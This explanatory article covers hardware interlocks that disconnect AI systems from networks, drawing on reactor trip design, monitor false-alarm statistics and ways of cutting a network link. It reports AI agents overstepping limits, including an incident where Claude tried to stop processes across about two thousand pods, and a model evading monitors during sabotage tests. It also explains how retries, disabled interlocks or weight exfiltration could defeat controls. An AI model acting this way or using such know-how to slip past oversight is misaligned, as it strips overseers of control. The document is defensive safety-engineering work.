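# Hardware interlocks that disconnect an AI system from outside networks and limit it to giving advice

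## The parts of an interlock and two examples

A hardware interlock for an AI system is a physical safety device that detects a defined sign of danger and then, without waiting for a person, disconnects the system from outside networks and removes its ability to act. The AI system keeps running in advisory-only mode, in which it can make recommendations to the people in charge but can't carry them out. The idea comes from industrial safety engineering. Chemical works, power stations and railways have relied for decades on devices that automatically stop a dangerous process, and the engineers who build them have standard terms for the parts and the ways they fail.

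An interlock is a device that prevents or stops an operation unless set conditions hold. For example, an interlock keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. A trip is the automatic action an interlock takes when its trigger condition is met. It puts the system into a safe state, which the designers choose in advance. A demand is an occasion that calls for a trip, and a spurious trip is one that happens when no danger is present.

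### The chain from sensor to final element

In *Functional safety*, Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition and final elements, such as valves, that bring about a safe state. *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017), a slide deck from the industrial controls maker Honeywell, lists the same parts under their names in IEC 61511, the international standard for the process industries. The standard's name for the logic is the logic solver, which reads the sensors and determines whether to trip.

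A nuclear reactor shows the whole chain. Control rods absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction when they are fully in the core. Electromagnets hold the rods up while the reactor runs, and if the current to the electromagnets is cut, the rods fall. The rest of the trip system determines when to cut the current and ensures that it is cut.

*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, describes the steps for plants designed by Combustion Engineering. Four separate sensors measure each important quantity, such as the pressure in a steam generator, and each sensor feeds its own channel. Inside a channel, a comparator checks the reading against a set point, the value at which the designers want a trip. The comparator keeps a group of relays energised until the reading reaches the set point. The comparator's output then drops to zero and the relays de-energise.

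Those relays feed six voting circuits, one for every possible pair of channels. Current in each circuit has two parallel paths and stops only when both channels of the pair have opened their contacts for the same quantity. The manual gives the example of a steam leak inside the containment building. Channel A's reading of containment pressure reaches its set point, 2.8 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, and nothing happens. Channel C then registers low pressure in the steam generator, but all six circuits still carry current because the two channels have reached set points for different quantities. When channel D also registers low steam generator pressure, current stops in the C-D circuit.

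The dead circuit releases the relays that control the trip breakers, the large switches between the power supply and the electromagnets. Each breaker stays closed only while its small "undervoltage" coil has power. When the coil loses power, it frees a lever, and energy stored in the breaker's mechanism opens the contacts. The electromagnets lose their current and the rods drop. In the standard terms, the comparators and voting circuits are the logic solver and the breakers are the final elements. Plants of the Westinghouse design use two trains of logic instead of this arrangement, but they also drop the rods by disconnecting the power. Opening either of two breakers does this, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*.

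The NRC manual gives a reason for each of the four channels. With one channel, a transmitter that failed toward a safe reading would leave the reactor without its trip. With two channels, either of which can trip the reactor, a transmitter that failed toward a dangerous reading would shut down a healthy plant. A two-out-of-three vote tolerates one failure of either kind. But a technician who tests one of three channels has to put it in the tripped condition, and a signal from either of the other two will then shut down the plant. With a fourth channel, the technician can take one out of service and still have a two-out-of-three vote. Any interlock for an AI system faces the same trade-off between missed and spurious trips, but the danger signs are much harder to measure than steam pressure.

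### Fail-safe design, safe states and latches

In the reactor, power keeps the process going and loss of power stops it. Engineers call this arrangement de-energise to trip. A broken wire or a dead power supply therefore has the same result as a real emergency. A device is fail-safe when its own foreseeable failures lead to the safe state, and de-energise to trip is the usual way to achieve this. The US general design criteria for nuclear plants, published in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), require a protection system that fails into a safe state, or into another state that the designers can show to be acceptable. This requirement covers disconnection, loss of energy, and harsh conditions such as fire, steam and radiation.

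Sensors can also be designed to fail safe. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, a failed sensor behaves as if it had detected an unwanted condition in the plant. That is the intended behavior, but the NRC manual allows for transmitters that fail the other way and give a normal reading when something is wrong, which is one reason for the voting.

The word "foreseeable" matters here because removing power does not help if the mechanism that should let go has worn out. On 22 and 25 February 1983, at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, both trip breakers received the automatic signal and failed to open. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear, after improper maintenance, in the undervoltage relays that should have released the breakers. A relay in a network cable would fail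 in the same way if its contacts had stuck together. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance for sites with major chemical hazards, describes final elements as frequently the most unreliable part of the tripping process.

Choosing the safe state is hard because switching something off isn't always safe. HSE separates passive protective actions, such as isolating a plant or removing its power, from active ones that something has to keep doing, such as emergency cooling. Active measures depend heavily on electricity, water or air, so their supply becomes part of the safety system. The reactor needs both kinds. Dropping the rods ends the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, and the design criteria in the eCFR require a separate system to remove that heat.

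A latch keeps the system in its tripped state until someone deliberately resets it. HSE says that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification. The case for this is stronger for a network link than for most machinery. If an interlock trips on suspicious outgoing traffic, cutting the link stops the traffic, so the sign of danger disappears at once. A device without a latch would then reconnect the AI system with the original fault still in place.

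Some protective actions leave the process running. When certain quantities near their trip points, the Combustion Engineering system produces a "pre-trip" signal that blocks the operators and the automatic control from withdrawing the control rods any further, which could make matters worse. HSE reserves "interlock" for devices like this one, which prevent a hazardous command and release automatically once conditions are right again, and uses "trip" for systems that act on a danger already under way. Common usage calls both interlocks. An AI interlock of the kind described above needs both functions, since it has to cut a link that is in use and then block commands that the AI system might send afterwards. The rod-withdrawal block is the reactor's closest parallel to the second function, because it removes one power to act and leaves the rest of the plant in service.

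### Why the interlock is separate from the controls

A plant's control system holds temperatures, levels and flows where the operators want them. The design criteria for US reactors require the protection system to be separate enough from it that protection still meets all its requirements if any single control component fails. This rules out the cheaper option of adding a few lines of trip logic to the control system, which already has its own sensors, processors and valves. Combustion Engineering met the rule by using different detectors for control and protection, with no shared inputs.

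Separation matters because a fault in the control system is often the source of the danger. If a tank's level sensor sticks at "half full", the controller keeps the inlet valve open. A trip that relies on the same sensor will never act, so the same fault causes the overflow and disables the protection against it. HSE therefore tells companies to count control-system failure among the ways a hazard starts, and to claim no risk reduction from the control system in their calculations. The two systems need not be totally isolated, though. HSE also recommends comparing the protective sensor's reading with the control system's, since a gap between them is a good sign that one has failed.

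HSE describes independence as the ability of a system to act alone, without depending on other systems or being open to influence from them. In a chemical plant the influence is usually physical, such as heat, vibration or a shared power supply. An AI system, unlike a reactor, could also take actions that disable its interlock. For example, an AI agent with administrator rights on the machine that runs the trip logic could switch the logic off, possibly as a side effect of an ordinary task. HSE's preference for simple final elements applies here too. It advises caution with programmable motor controls, because they can fail in ways that are hard to predict, and says that a trip signal can normally act directly on the last switch in the line.

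### Kill switches, air gaps, sandboxes and refusals

Several other safeguards sound like interlocks. They differ in who or what acts, when, and on which part of the system.

| Safeguard | Who or what acts | When | On which part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Sensors and a logic solver outside the AI system | When the danger sign reaches its set point | The outside links and the power to act |
| Manual kill switch | A person | After noticing the danger and deciding to act | Usually the power supply or the whole service |
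| Air gap | The engineers who leave out the connection | Once, before operation begins | The network link, permanently |
| Sandbox | Software around the AI system | At every attempted action | The files, programs and addresses within reach |
| Refusal training | The model itself | At every request | Its own output |

A kill switch depends on someone who is awake, watching and willing to stop an expensive service on incomplete evidence. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. The switch is still worth including. Operators at Salem tripped the reactor by hand when the automatic trip failed, and the Westinghouse system accepts both manual and automatic trips.

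An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. If the system can do its work without a connection, an air gap is simpler than an interlock because there is no link to cut, and so no trip mechanism that can malfunction. An interlock is for systems whose owners want the link during normal operation.

The sandbox and the trained refusal are closer to the control system than to the trip. A sandbox is a restricted software environment that limits what a program can reach. It often runs on the same machine as the program it contains, so one flaw can open the boundary and defeat any alarm that depends on it. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and it is valuable because it can prevent many demands on the interlock. But the interlock is there to catch failures of the model, and refusal depends on that same model, so the problem is the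 same as with the stuck level sensor.

### Example A: a waterworks

Example A is an imaginary waterworks where an AI system sets the pump speeds and the doses of treatment chemicals such as chlorine. The system has a link to its vendor's cloud, which the vendor uses to monitor performance and send software updates.

The main hazard is a wrong dose of chemicals in the town's drinking water. Bad pump commands could also burst a main or let the pressure fall. The cause might be an error in the model, a faulty sensor, or an intruder who gets in through the vendor connection, which is the only link to the outside. Internal links connect the AI system to the pump drives and the dosing equipment, and it can act only by sending settings over those links.

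HSE's guidance on remote diagnostic systems distinguishes a passive mode, for monitoring only, from an active mode that can operate the plant and an interactive mode that allows software changes. The vendor link in Example A is interactive, the most powerful of the three. HSE also asks companies to consider whether a fault could let a link operate outside its permitted mode, so a "monitoring only" setting is weaker protection than a cable that can't carry commands.

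In the same guidance, HSE describes letting an expert system or a learning system control a process directly as novel, and says that expert systems normally serve as support tools for operators. The guidance is old (parts of IEC 61508, the general standard for such equipment, were still drafts when HSE wrote it), so it is poor evidence about current practice. But it suggests that advisory-only mode would return the waterworks to an arrangement the industry already knew.

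Shutting everything down would be a bad safe state here, because the town needs water and the pipes need pressure. A better candidate is to physically disconnect the vendor link and block the AI system's commands, while ordinary controllers hold the pumps and doses at settings the operators have approved. The AI system's recommendations go to a screen. In HSE's terms, this state is partly active because it needs electricity and working conventional controls. It also needs staff, since fixed doses become wrong as the quality of the incoming water changes.

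### Example B: an agent cluster

Example B is a data-centre cluster that runs AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code. The agents have internet access because much of their work requires it.

The hazard is mostly outside the building. An agent might break into someone else's computers, send out confidential data, or copy the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a server beyond its owner's control. The links to cut include the main internet connections, any private lines to cloud services or partner companies, and the network that engineers use to manage the machines remotely, which is easy to overlook. The powers to act include running code, using passwords and access keys, sending messages, spending money and starting further agents.

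In a candidate safe state, every outside link is disconnected, no tools are running and no access keys are usable. The logs are intact, and the model can still answer questions from staff at a terminal inside the building. No town depends on these machines for water, so stopping them is physically much less dangerous than stopping the pumps in Example A, but it may be expensive for the owner and any customers who share the cluster.

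Cutting the connection does not affect anything that has already left the cluster. If an agent has started a program on an outside server, that program will keep running after the interlock trips. Reactor fuel also keeps producing heat after the control rods drop, but a reactor has a cooling system, and the cluster's owner may have no equivalent. An interlock for Example B therefore has to trip before the agents gain a foothold on outside systems, often on weaker evidence than a chlorine reading.

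## What should trip the interlock

A trigger has to respond to real danger early enough to limit the harm, without tripping when there is no danger. No instrument directly shows that an AI system is about to misuse its access, so designers have to rely on indirect signs. They can measure physical or network quantities, such as the amount of data leaving the building. They can check whether someone has tampered with the equipment or software. They can set up a heartbeat, a signal that a device sends at regular intervals, and trip the interlock if the signal stops. Or they can use a classifier, usually another AI model, to label records of the AI system's behavior as harmful or harmless.

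| Trigger | How designers specify it | How they test it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network or physical quantity | As a list of addresses or a number | Send forbidden traffic and see whether the link opens | Harm that uses permitted addresses and small volumes |
| Integrity signal | As a yes-or-no condition | Open the enclosure, or load unapproved code | Harm done with approved software |
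| Missing heartbeat | As a time limit | Unplug the sender | A fault that leaves the sender running |
| Classifier's judgement | In words and examples | Run it on labelled cases, which may not resemble the next incident | Unfamiliar misbehavior and ambiguous permissions |

### Network traffic

The waterworks in Example A has only one outside link, which goes to the vendor, so the engineers can list the vendor's addresses and trip the interlock on traffic to any other address. A technician can test this rule in minutes by sending a harmless message to an unlisted address. In Example B, the same rule would trip the interlock constantly because the agents browse the open web and visit new addresses all day.

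Where a list of service addresses is practical, the address is very informative. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with unapproved AI agents on company computers, compares an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script in the same shell with the same pattern of connections, but used a different remote service. Rules based on behavior alone had to flag both or neither, while a rule that included the service's address flagged only the agent.

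A limit on volume works even when the destination is unknown. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. A strict limit can keep legitimate users from getting the model's answers. But text compresses extremely well and model weights generally don't, so compressing the answers lets the owner set a tighter limit.

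*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft that describes data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable state attackers. It proposes hardware that caps the rate at which data leaves the area holding the weights, and the cap still applies if every detector misses a theft. The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and says that owners need other controls where this is false. A cap only slows traffic, so it isn't a trigger by itself, but an interlock could trip when traffic stays at the cap for too long or when the day's total passes a quota.

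*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a "one-in-one-out" policy for servers that only answer requests, under which every outgoing message must match an incoming request. An unmatched message would be a simple trip condition. This condition suits a chatbot better than the agents in Example B, which start many connections themselves.

### Integrity signals and heartbeats

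A switch on an enclosure door is the simplest integrity signal. Thiergart and colleagues also want AI chips that detect tampering, run only code with an approved cryptographic signature, and prove cryptographically that they are in the expected state. The chips could also erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. Buyers would test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, for example by checking that the chips reject unsigned code. Because such a test has a clear pass mark, an integrity signal is easier to trust than a judgement about behavior.

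Approved software can still do harm. The same draft describes "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations to get data out. Every signature would be valid, so an interlock that relied on signatures would not trip. A model that pursues a harmful goal could also run on genuine software. Current hardware also has gaps. According to the draft, code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a protected part of the host computer's processor, and the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks.

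A heartbeat signal trips the interlock if the monitoring itself stops. Suppose the machine that runs a classifier sends a pulse to the logic solver every second, and the logic solver trips after three missed pulses. If the machine crashes or someone unplugs it, the interlock trips about three seconds later. This works like de-energise to trip, with loss of the pulse taking the place of loss of power. Tripping after one missed pulse would be faster, but every brief network fault would then trip the interlock.

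A pulse can mislead if it comes from a separate program that keeps running after the classifier has frozen. It is better to send the pulse only when the classifier has just completed a real check, such as correctly flagging a known bad example. Even then, the pulse is evidence only that the monitor is running, and the monitor could still miss the next attack.

### The base-rate problem

If real dangers are rare, even an accurate trigger will mostly trip when nothing is wrong. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 actions a day, or 3.65 million a year. It wrongly flags 1 harmless action in 10,000, it detects 95% of real dangers, and one real danger occurs each year. On average, the interlock then trips 365 times a year on harmless actions and 0.95 times on a real danger. The share of trips that are real is

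0.95 ÷ (365 + 0.95) ≈ 0.26%

or about 1 in 385. Better detection barely changes this, since a monitor that caught every real danger would raise the share only to 0.27%. The false-alarm rate is what matters. To bring spurious trips down to one a year, it would have to be about 1 in 3.65 million, and even then only about half of all trips would be real.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked through the same problem for software that detects computer break-ins. His example was a small site that produces a million log records a day, with two real intrusions that affect ten records each. With perfect detection, two-thirds of alarms are real if the false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are real if it is 1 in 1,000. Real events in the interlock example are about 70 times rarer than in Axelsson's, so the trigger has to be much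 stricter. Erbacher, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), argued that people in the field still lacked a clear understanding of what a "low" false-alarm rate is.

The calculation treats the checks as independent, so a false alarm on one action doesn't make a false alarm on the next more likely. In practice, false alarms probably come in bunches. A software update might cause the classifier to misread a common command and flag it every time, for instance. The average stays at 365 false alarms a year, but the number of trips can fall because a latched interlock trips once and stays tripped. If false alarms came in bursts of 20 and each burst caused one trip, there would be about 18 spurious trips a year. The number falls only if staff fix the cause before they reset the interlock, because otherwise it will trip again almost immediately.

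Dependence also affects detection. In Axelsson's example, the average intrusion leaves ten records, and a monitor with an independent 95% chance of catching each one would almost never miss all ten. But if it misses the first record because it can't detect that kind of attack, it will probably miss the other nine too.

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 3.65 million is also hard to demonstrate. By a common rule of thumb, 95% confidence requires about three times that many harmless checks, or 11 million, without a false alarm. At 10,000 checks a day, this takes three years, and a major update to the monitor or the AI system could make the earlier results irrelevant.

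### What a spurious trip costs

In a process plant, a spurious trip stops production, and restarting is also dangerous. At the waterworks, staff would have to watch the conventional controls more closely until someone reset the interlock. In the agent cluster, the owner would lose unfinished work and customers would lose service. If each investigation and reset took an hour, 365 trips would take up about 4% of the year.

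People also stop trusting a device that is usually wrong, and operators who distrust an interlock have a reason to bypass it. Axelsson thought most operators would lose all faith in a system if half its alarms were false, though he based this on research in industrial plants because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. *Detecting Shadow AI* similarly claims that software developers stop trusting a detector within a day if it interrupts every build.

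An attacker could exploit false alarms. Axelsson repeats an old piece of security lore that intruders should test an alarm system during normal working hours, because staff who are used to false alarms will react more slowly. An interlock also lets anyone who can imitate the danger sign shut the system down at will.

### How often AI monitors are wrong

Measured error rates for classifiers are far higher than 1 in 3.65 million. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives figures for a classifier that checks the actions of Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, before they run. A fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examines the flagged actions, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% in a sample of 10,000 real actions. At 10,000 checks a day, that would still be 40 false alarms a day, or 14,600 a year.

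The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what the agent's user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. That mistake is likely to recur if the agent tries something similar, so the misses aren't independent.

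A person asked to confirm each alarm may miss more dangers than an automatic classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for permission. The testers missed 86.4% of these commands, and the classifier missed 11%. Their miss rate rose from about 83% early in a session to about 95% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own code. Anthropic was also measuring its own product. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases. Anthropic then strengthened it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

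Academic researchers have found a wider range. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of them harmless. Miss rates ran from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. The researchers then trained a small model on examples of misbehavior. Training it to spot safety violations in code cut its miss rate on that task from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on "specification gaming" in code (exploiting loopholes in a task to appear successful) rose to 86%. Even after training on the full set of examples, the model missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. This is a serious weakness for an interlock, which needs to catch misbehavior that its designers haven't seen before.

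Results also depend heavily on how hard the test is. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary and so weaker evidence, reports a stress test of auto mode, the Claude Code setting that uses this classifier. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. These figures include actions that auto mode allows without running the classifier, such as edits to files inside the project. For the actions the classifier does judge, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-alarm rate was 31.9%. The testers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Ordinary work probably contains fewer such cases, but an interlock also has to handle unusual situations.

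Some monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but that reasoning may be getting less reliable as evidence. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. These findings come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

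On these figures, a single flag from a classifier shouldn't trip the whole interlock. Requiring two classifiers to agree would reduce spurious trips, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

### The time budget

An interlock also has to be fast enough. The requirement is

detection time + decision time + cutting time < time to harm

Detection ends when the sensor or monitor registers the danger sign, decision ends when the logic solver sends the trip command, and cutting ends when the link is disconnected.

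Slow detection matters much more than a slow relay for cutting the network link. A link that runs at 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so 6.25 gigabytes can leave in 5 seconds and a terabyte in a little over 13 minutes. If the relay takes 50 milliseconds to cut the link, one ten times faster would keep about 56 megabytes from leaving. A monitor that raised the alarm after 5 seconds instead of 60 would keep almost 69 gigabytes from leaving, over a thousand times as much.

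No relay is fast enough to stop a small secret from leaving. A one-kilobyte file of access keys crosses the same link in less than a microsecond, and a single destructive command can be just as short. In these cases the check has to come before the action, as in Claude Code, where an action waits for the classifier's decision. A slow check then delays the user's work, but nothing leaves in the meantime. This is feasible for individual commands but much less practical for every packet on a busy link.

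A rate cap increases the time to harm. At 10 megabits a second, sending a terabyte takes more than nine days instead of 800 seconds, which gives people time to read the logs and investigate a suspicious pattern. The cap doesn't protect the access keys, which would still take less than a millisecond to send.

The need for speed makes the base-rate problem harder to solve, because one way to reduce spurious trips is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so it proposes "waiting-time policies". For an interlock, any wait uses up part of the time budget. Five extra seconds might be acceptable if the danger is theft of a terabyte of weights, but not if it is theft of a password.

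### Simple triggers and graded responses

The numbers above support using simple triggers. An engineer can write down a volume limit exactly and test it by exceeding it. An AI system's arguments also can't change a byte counter's reading, but they could persuade a classifier to make a bad decision. To prevent this, Anthropic's designers removed Claude's own explanations from what the classifier reads.

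Anthropic has since added simpler rules alongside the classifier's judgement. Its August post describes "hard deny" rules for actions the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The system also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, since the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

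However, simple triggers miss harm that has no obvious physical sign. In one incident that Anthropic describes, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A limit on outgoing data would not have helped, because all the damage would have been inside the cluster. The waterworks has a similar problem, because a dangerous chlorine setting travels over an internal link and looks like any other setting. A chlorine sensor in the water could detect that error, but no instrument measures whether an agent has quietly sabotaged code.

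One way to avoid this is to match the response to the strength of the evidence, as the reactor's pre-trip block on the control rods does. In Claude Code, a single flag blocks one action and the agent can look for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and prompts a person to step in. If the agent is running unattended, the system ends the process.

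Whether this rule would suit an interlock depends on whether false alarms are independent. If they are, and the false-alarm rate is 0.4%, three in a row would occur about once every four years at 10,000 checks a day. But an agent that has just had an action blocked will often try something similar. If each retry had a 50% chance of another false alarm, there would be about ten such runs a day. False alarms also accumulate over a long session, so at 0.4% an agent would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 harmless actions, which is half a day's work in this example. A limit on the rate of flags would avoid this better than a limit on the total.

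Retries also help an agent that is doing something dangerous. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and the attempts are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts gets through. So the mild response suits only actions whose damage people can limit or reverse, and the owner still needs hard limits for everything else.

In Example B, a single classifier flag could block one action, and a cluster of flags could put the agents into advisory-only mode while staff investigate. An exceeded data quota, an opened enclosure or a lost heartbeat would trip the whole interlock immediately. The classifier could add restrictions, but it could not delay or cancel a trip caused by one of these simple triggers.

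## Ways to cut a network link

When the logic solver signals a trip, a final element has to stop the traffic. Engineers can put this element in the cable, the equipment at the end of the cable, the network's software, or the accounts that outside services accept. The closer it is to the cable, the less software has to work correctly for the cut to succeed.

| Method | Time to cut | If the power fails | Who can reverse it | How to check that the link is dead |
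|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay or optical switch in the cable | Milliseconds | The link opens or stays as it was, depending on the type | Anyone who controls the switch's command channel | Send a test signal across the gap |
| Power removed from the transceiver | Usually under a second | The link goes dead | Anyone who controls the power supply | Measure the light or signal at the far end |
| Data diode | None, because one direction never exists | Both directions stop | Someone who rewires it by hand | Inspect the cabling and look for light on the return path |
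| Block on a separate network processor | Milliseconds after the command arrives | Traffic usually stops | Its administrators, or an attacker who takes it over | Send test packets |
| Firewall or routing change | Under a second to minutes | Traffic usually stops, but some devices let it all through | Any network administrator | Send test packets along every route |
| Revoked credentials | Seconds to hours | Nothing changes at the outside services | The account's administrator | Try the old credentials at each service |

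The relay's time comes from a product test. The others are rough figures that vary with the equipment.

### Cuts in the cable

A relay is an electrically operated switch. Opening a relay in a copper network cable has the same effect as unplugging the cable. An optical switch interrupts a fibre link, for example by moving a tiny mirror so that the light no longer reaches the far end.

Goldilock, a British company, sells a relay box called FireBreak. Computer Weekly's *Securing Your Crown Jewels*, a product tester's account, compares it to a smart patch panel that connects or disconnects a port within milliseconds. Staff can control it from a separate management console or by authenticated text message, and other programs can control it through an API (a software interface). A text message can take several seconds to arrive, which adds to the switching time. *Information Systems and Network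 Segregation Service* (2026), a brochure from the reseller Brookcourt Solutions, lists versions for copper and fibre.

Whether a power cut disconnects the link depends on the relay. In a de-energise-to-trip design, a coil holds the contacts closed against a spring, so they open when the current stops. A latching relay needs current only to change position, so it stays where it was when the power fails. Made in Britain's *Manufactured by Goldilock Secure Limited*, a trade listing, describes a "connected mode", in which the link works until someone disconnects it, and a "disconnected mode", in which it stays cut until someone connects it. An interlock needs a link that works in normal use but opens when it loses power, which a buyer can test by unplugging the box.

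A technician can check the cut by sending a known signal into one side and looking for it on the other. The box's status light is weaker evidence, because it may show only the last command. Relay contacts sometimes weld shut, so safety relays have a second set of contacts mechanically linked to the main contacts. The second set can't signal "open" while a main contact is stuck shut.

A transceiver converts a computer's electrical signals into light or radio waves and back. It can't send or receive without power, so a switch in its power line can also serve as the final element. Many network switches can turn off a transceiver's transmitter with a software command, but this leaves the power connected, and the same software can turn the transmitter back on.

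### Data diodes

A data diode permanently removes one direction of a link, so nothing has to trigger it. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026), Story and den Besten built one for about $70, although some commercial models cost more than $100,000. They used two media converters, small boxes that join copper network cable to fibre. A splitter sent the first converter's light to the second converter and back to the first one's input, because the Ethernet link can't start without an incoming signal. They covered the second converter's transmit port with electrical tape. Other builders remove the transmitter from one side and the receiver from the other, according to *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021), a paper on industrial control systems.

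The drawback is that the receiver can't ask the sender to resend data. Most internet connections begin with an exchange of messages and continue with acknowledgements, so they need extra software on each side of a diode to imitate the missing replies. Lost data can't be recovered unless the sender included spare copies or error-correcting codes. In Story and den Besten's tests, 99.99% of the losses happened because the receiving program processed packets too slowly. With netcat, a common tool for sending data, only 93.89% of transfers succeeded.

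Which way a diode should point depends on the hazard. An inward diode lets information in and keeps secrets from leaving over that link, even if an attacker controls every computer inside. An outward diode lets a site report its condition and shields it from outside commands. The agents in Example B couldn't work through either kind, because loading a web page requires sending a request out and receiving a reply. In Example A, an outward diode would let the vendor monitor the plant but not update its software.

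A diode could also carry readings from the plant's sensors to the AI system, so that no command could come back over that cable. Commands would travel over a separate cable, which the interlock could cut. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests a similar approach for industrial sites under attack. If a diode carries the site's logs out, staff may be able to leave it running while they disconnect everything else. NCSC advises against putting a diode in each direction and joining them with ordinary software, since this recreates a two-way link.

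### Network equipment and credentials

A separate network processor sits on a card between a server and the network and runs its own software. All traffic passes through it, so it can drop every packet on command. An AI agent that takes over the server's operating system doesn't automatically control the card, so a block on the card is safer than one on the server itself. But the card has software, administrators and usually a management connection, and an attacker could use any of these to lift the block.

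A firewall checks traffic against a list of rules, and a routing change removes the path that traffic would take. NCSC accepts a change of network rules in place of physical disconnection, but only on secure, up-to-date equipment, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in a firewall can rewrite its rules. Story and den Besten don't count a firewall as a data diode for the same reason.

Rule changes can fail without an attacker too. A firewall that tracks connections may keep passing traffic on those that began before the change, so the interlock has to end existing connections as well as block new ones. Traffic may also take another route. Some security devices join their two cables together when they lose power, which keeps the network running when an interlock would need to cut the connection. A firewall may also load an older set of rules when it restarts.

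Revoking an AI system's credentials makes outside services stop accepting its passwords and access keys. NCSC gives the example of a site that can suspend a supplier's remote access if attackers compromise that supplier, while leaving other suppliers connected. The outside service enforces the revocation, so it works whichever network path the AI system uses. However, some services accept a signed pass until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it, so access can continue for minutes or hours after revocation.

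### What makes it a hardware interlock

Engineers can find out how far an interlock depends on software by listing every part, from the sensor to the switch, that must work correctly for the cut to happen. In a hardware interlock, none of those parts is software. Fixed circuits detect the danger sign, determine whether to make the cut and operate the switch, and no network message can change how they work. The reactor's pressure trip, with its comparators, relays and breakers, fits this definition.

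A relay controlled by ordinary software is only partly a hardware interlock. Suppose a program on a server counts outgoing data and uses an API to open the relay when the count passes a quota. Cutting the link then depends on the counting program, the server's operating system, the network connection to the relay box, the box's own software, and the relay. If the program crashes or an attacker takes over the server, the relay stays closed and the link stays connected.

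Michael Vallas, Goldilock's technical principal, claims in SC Media UK's *Break the Link* that hardware isolation has no IP address and no exploitable code. This fairly describes a pair of relay contacts, but not everything that can operate them. ADS Group's *Goldilock upgrades its FireBreak network isolation solution* quotes a tester who used other companies' threat-detection software to shut ports automatically.

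The relay is still valuable in this arrangement because, once it opens, nothing can cross the gap unless the software can also close it. The owner should therefore make a second list, of everything that could reconnect the link. If a text message or an API command is enough, the box has no real latch, and an agent that obtained the right credentials could reconnect the link. Requiring a physical key at the box would prevent this.

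Engineers can also make the interlock less dependent on the software. The counting program could send regular pulses, called a heartbeat, to a simple timing circuit that holds the relay closed. If the program crashes, the pulses stop and the relay opens the link. An attacker could prevent this by keeping the pulses going, so a fixed circuit that measures traffic, or a switch on the enclosure door, can have its own contact in series with the relay's coil. If any of these contacts opens, it cuts the current to the coil and opens the link, even if the software is still sending pulses.

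### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, shows what can happen when software replaces hardware interlocks. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

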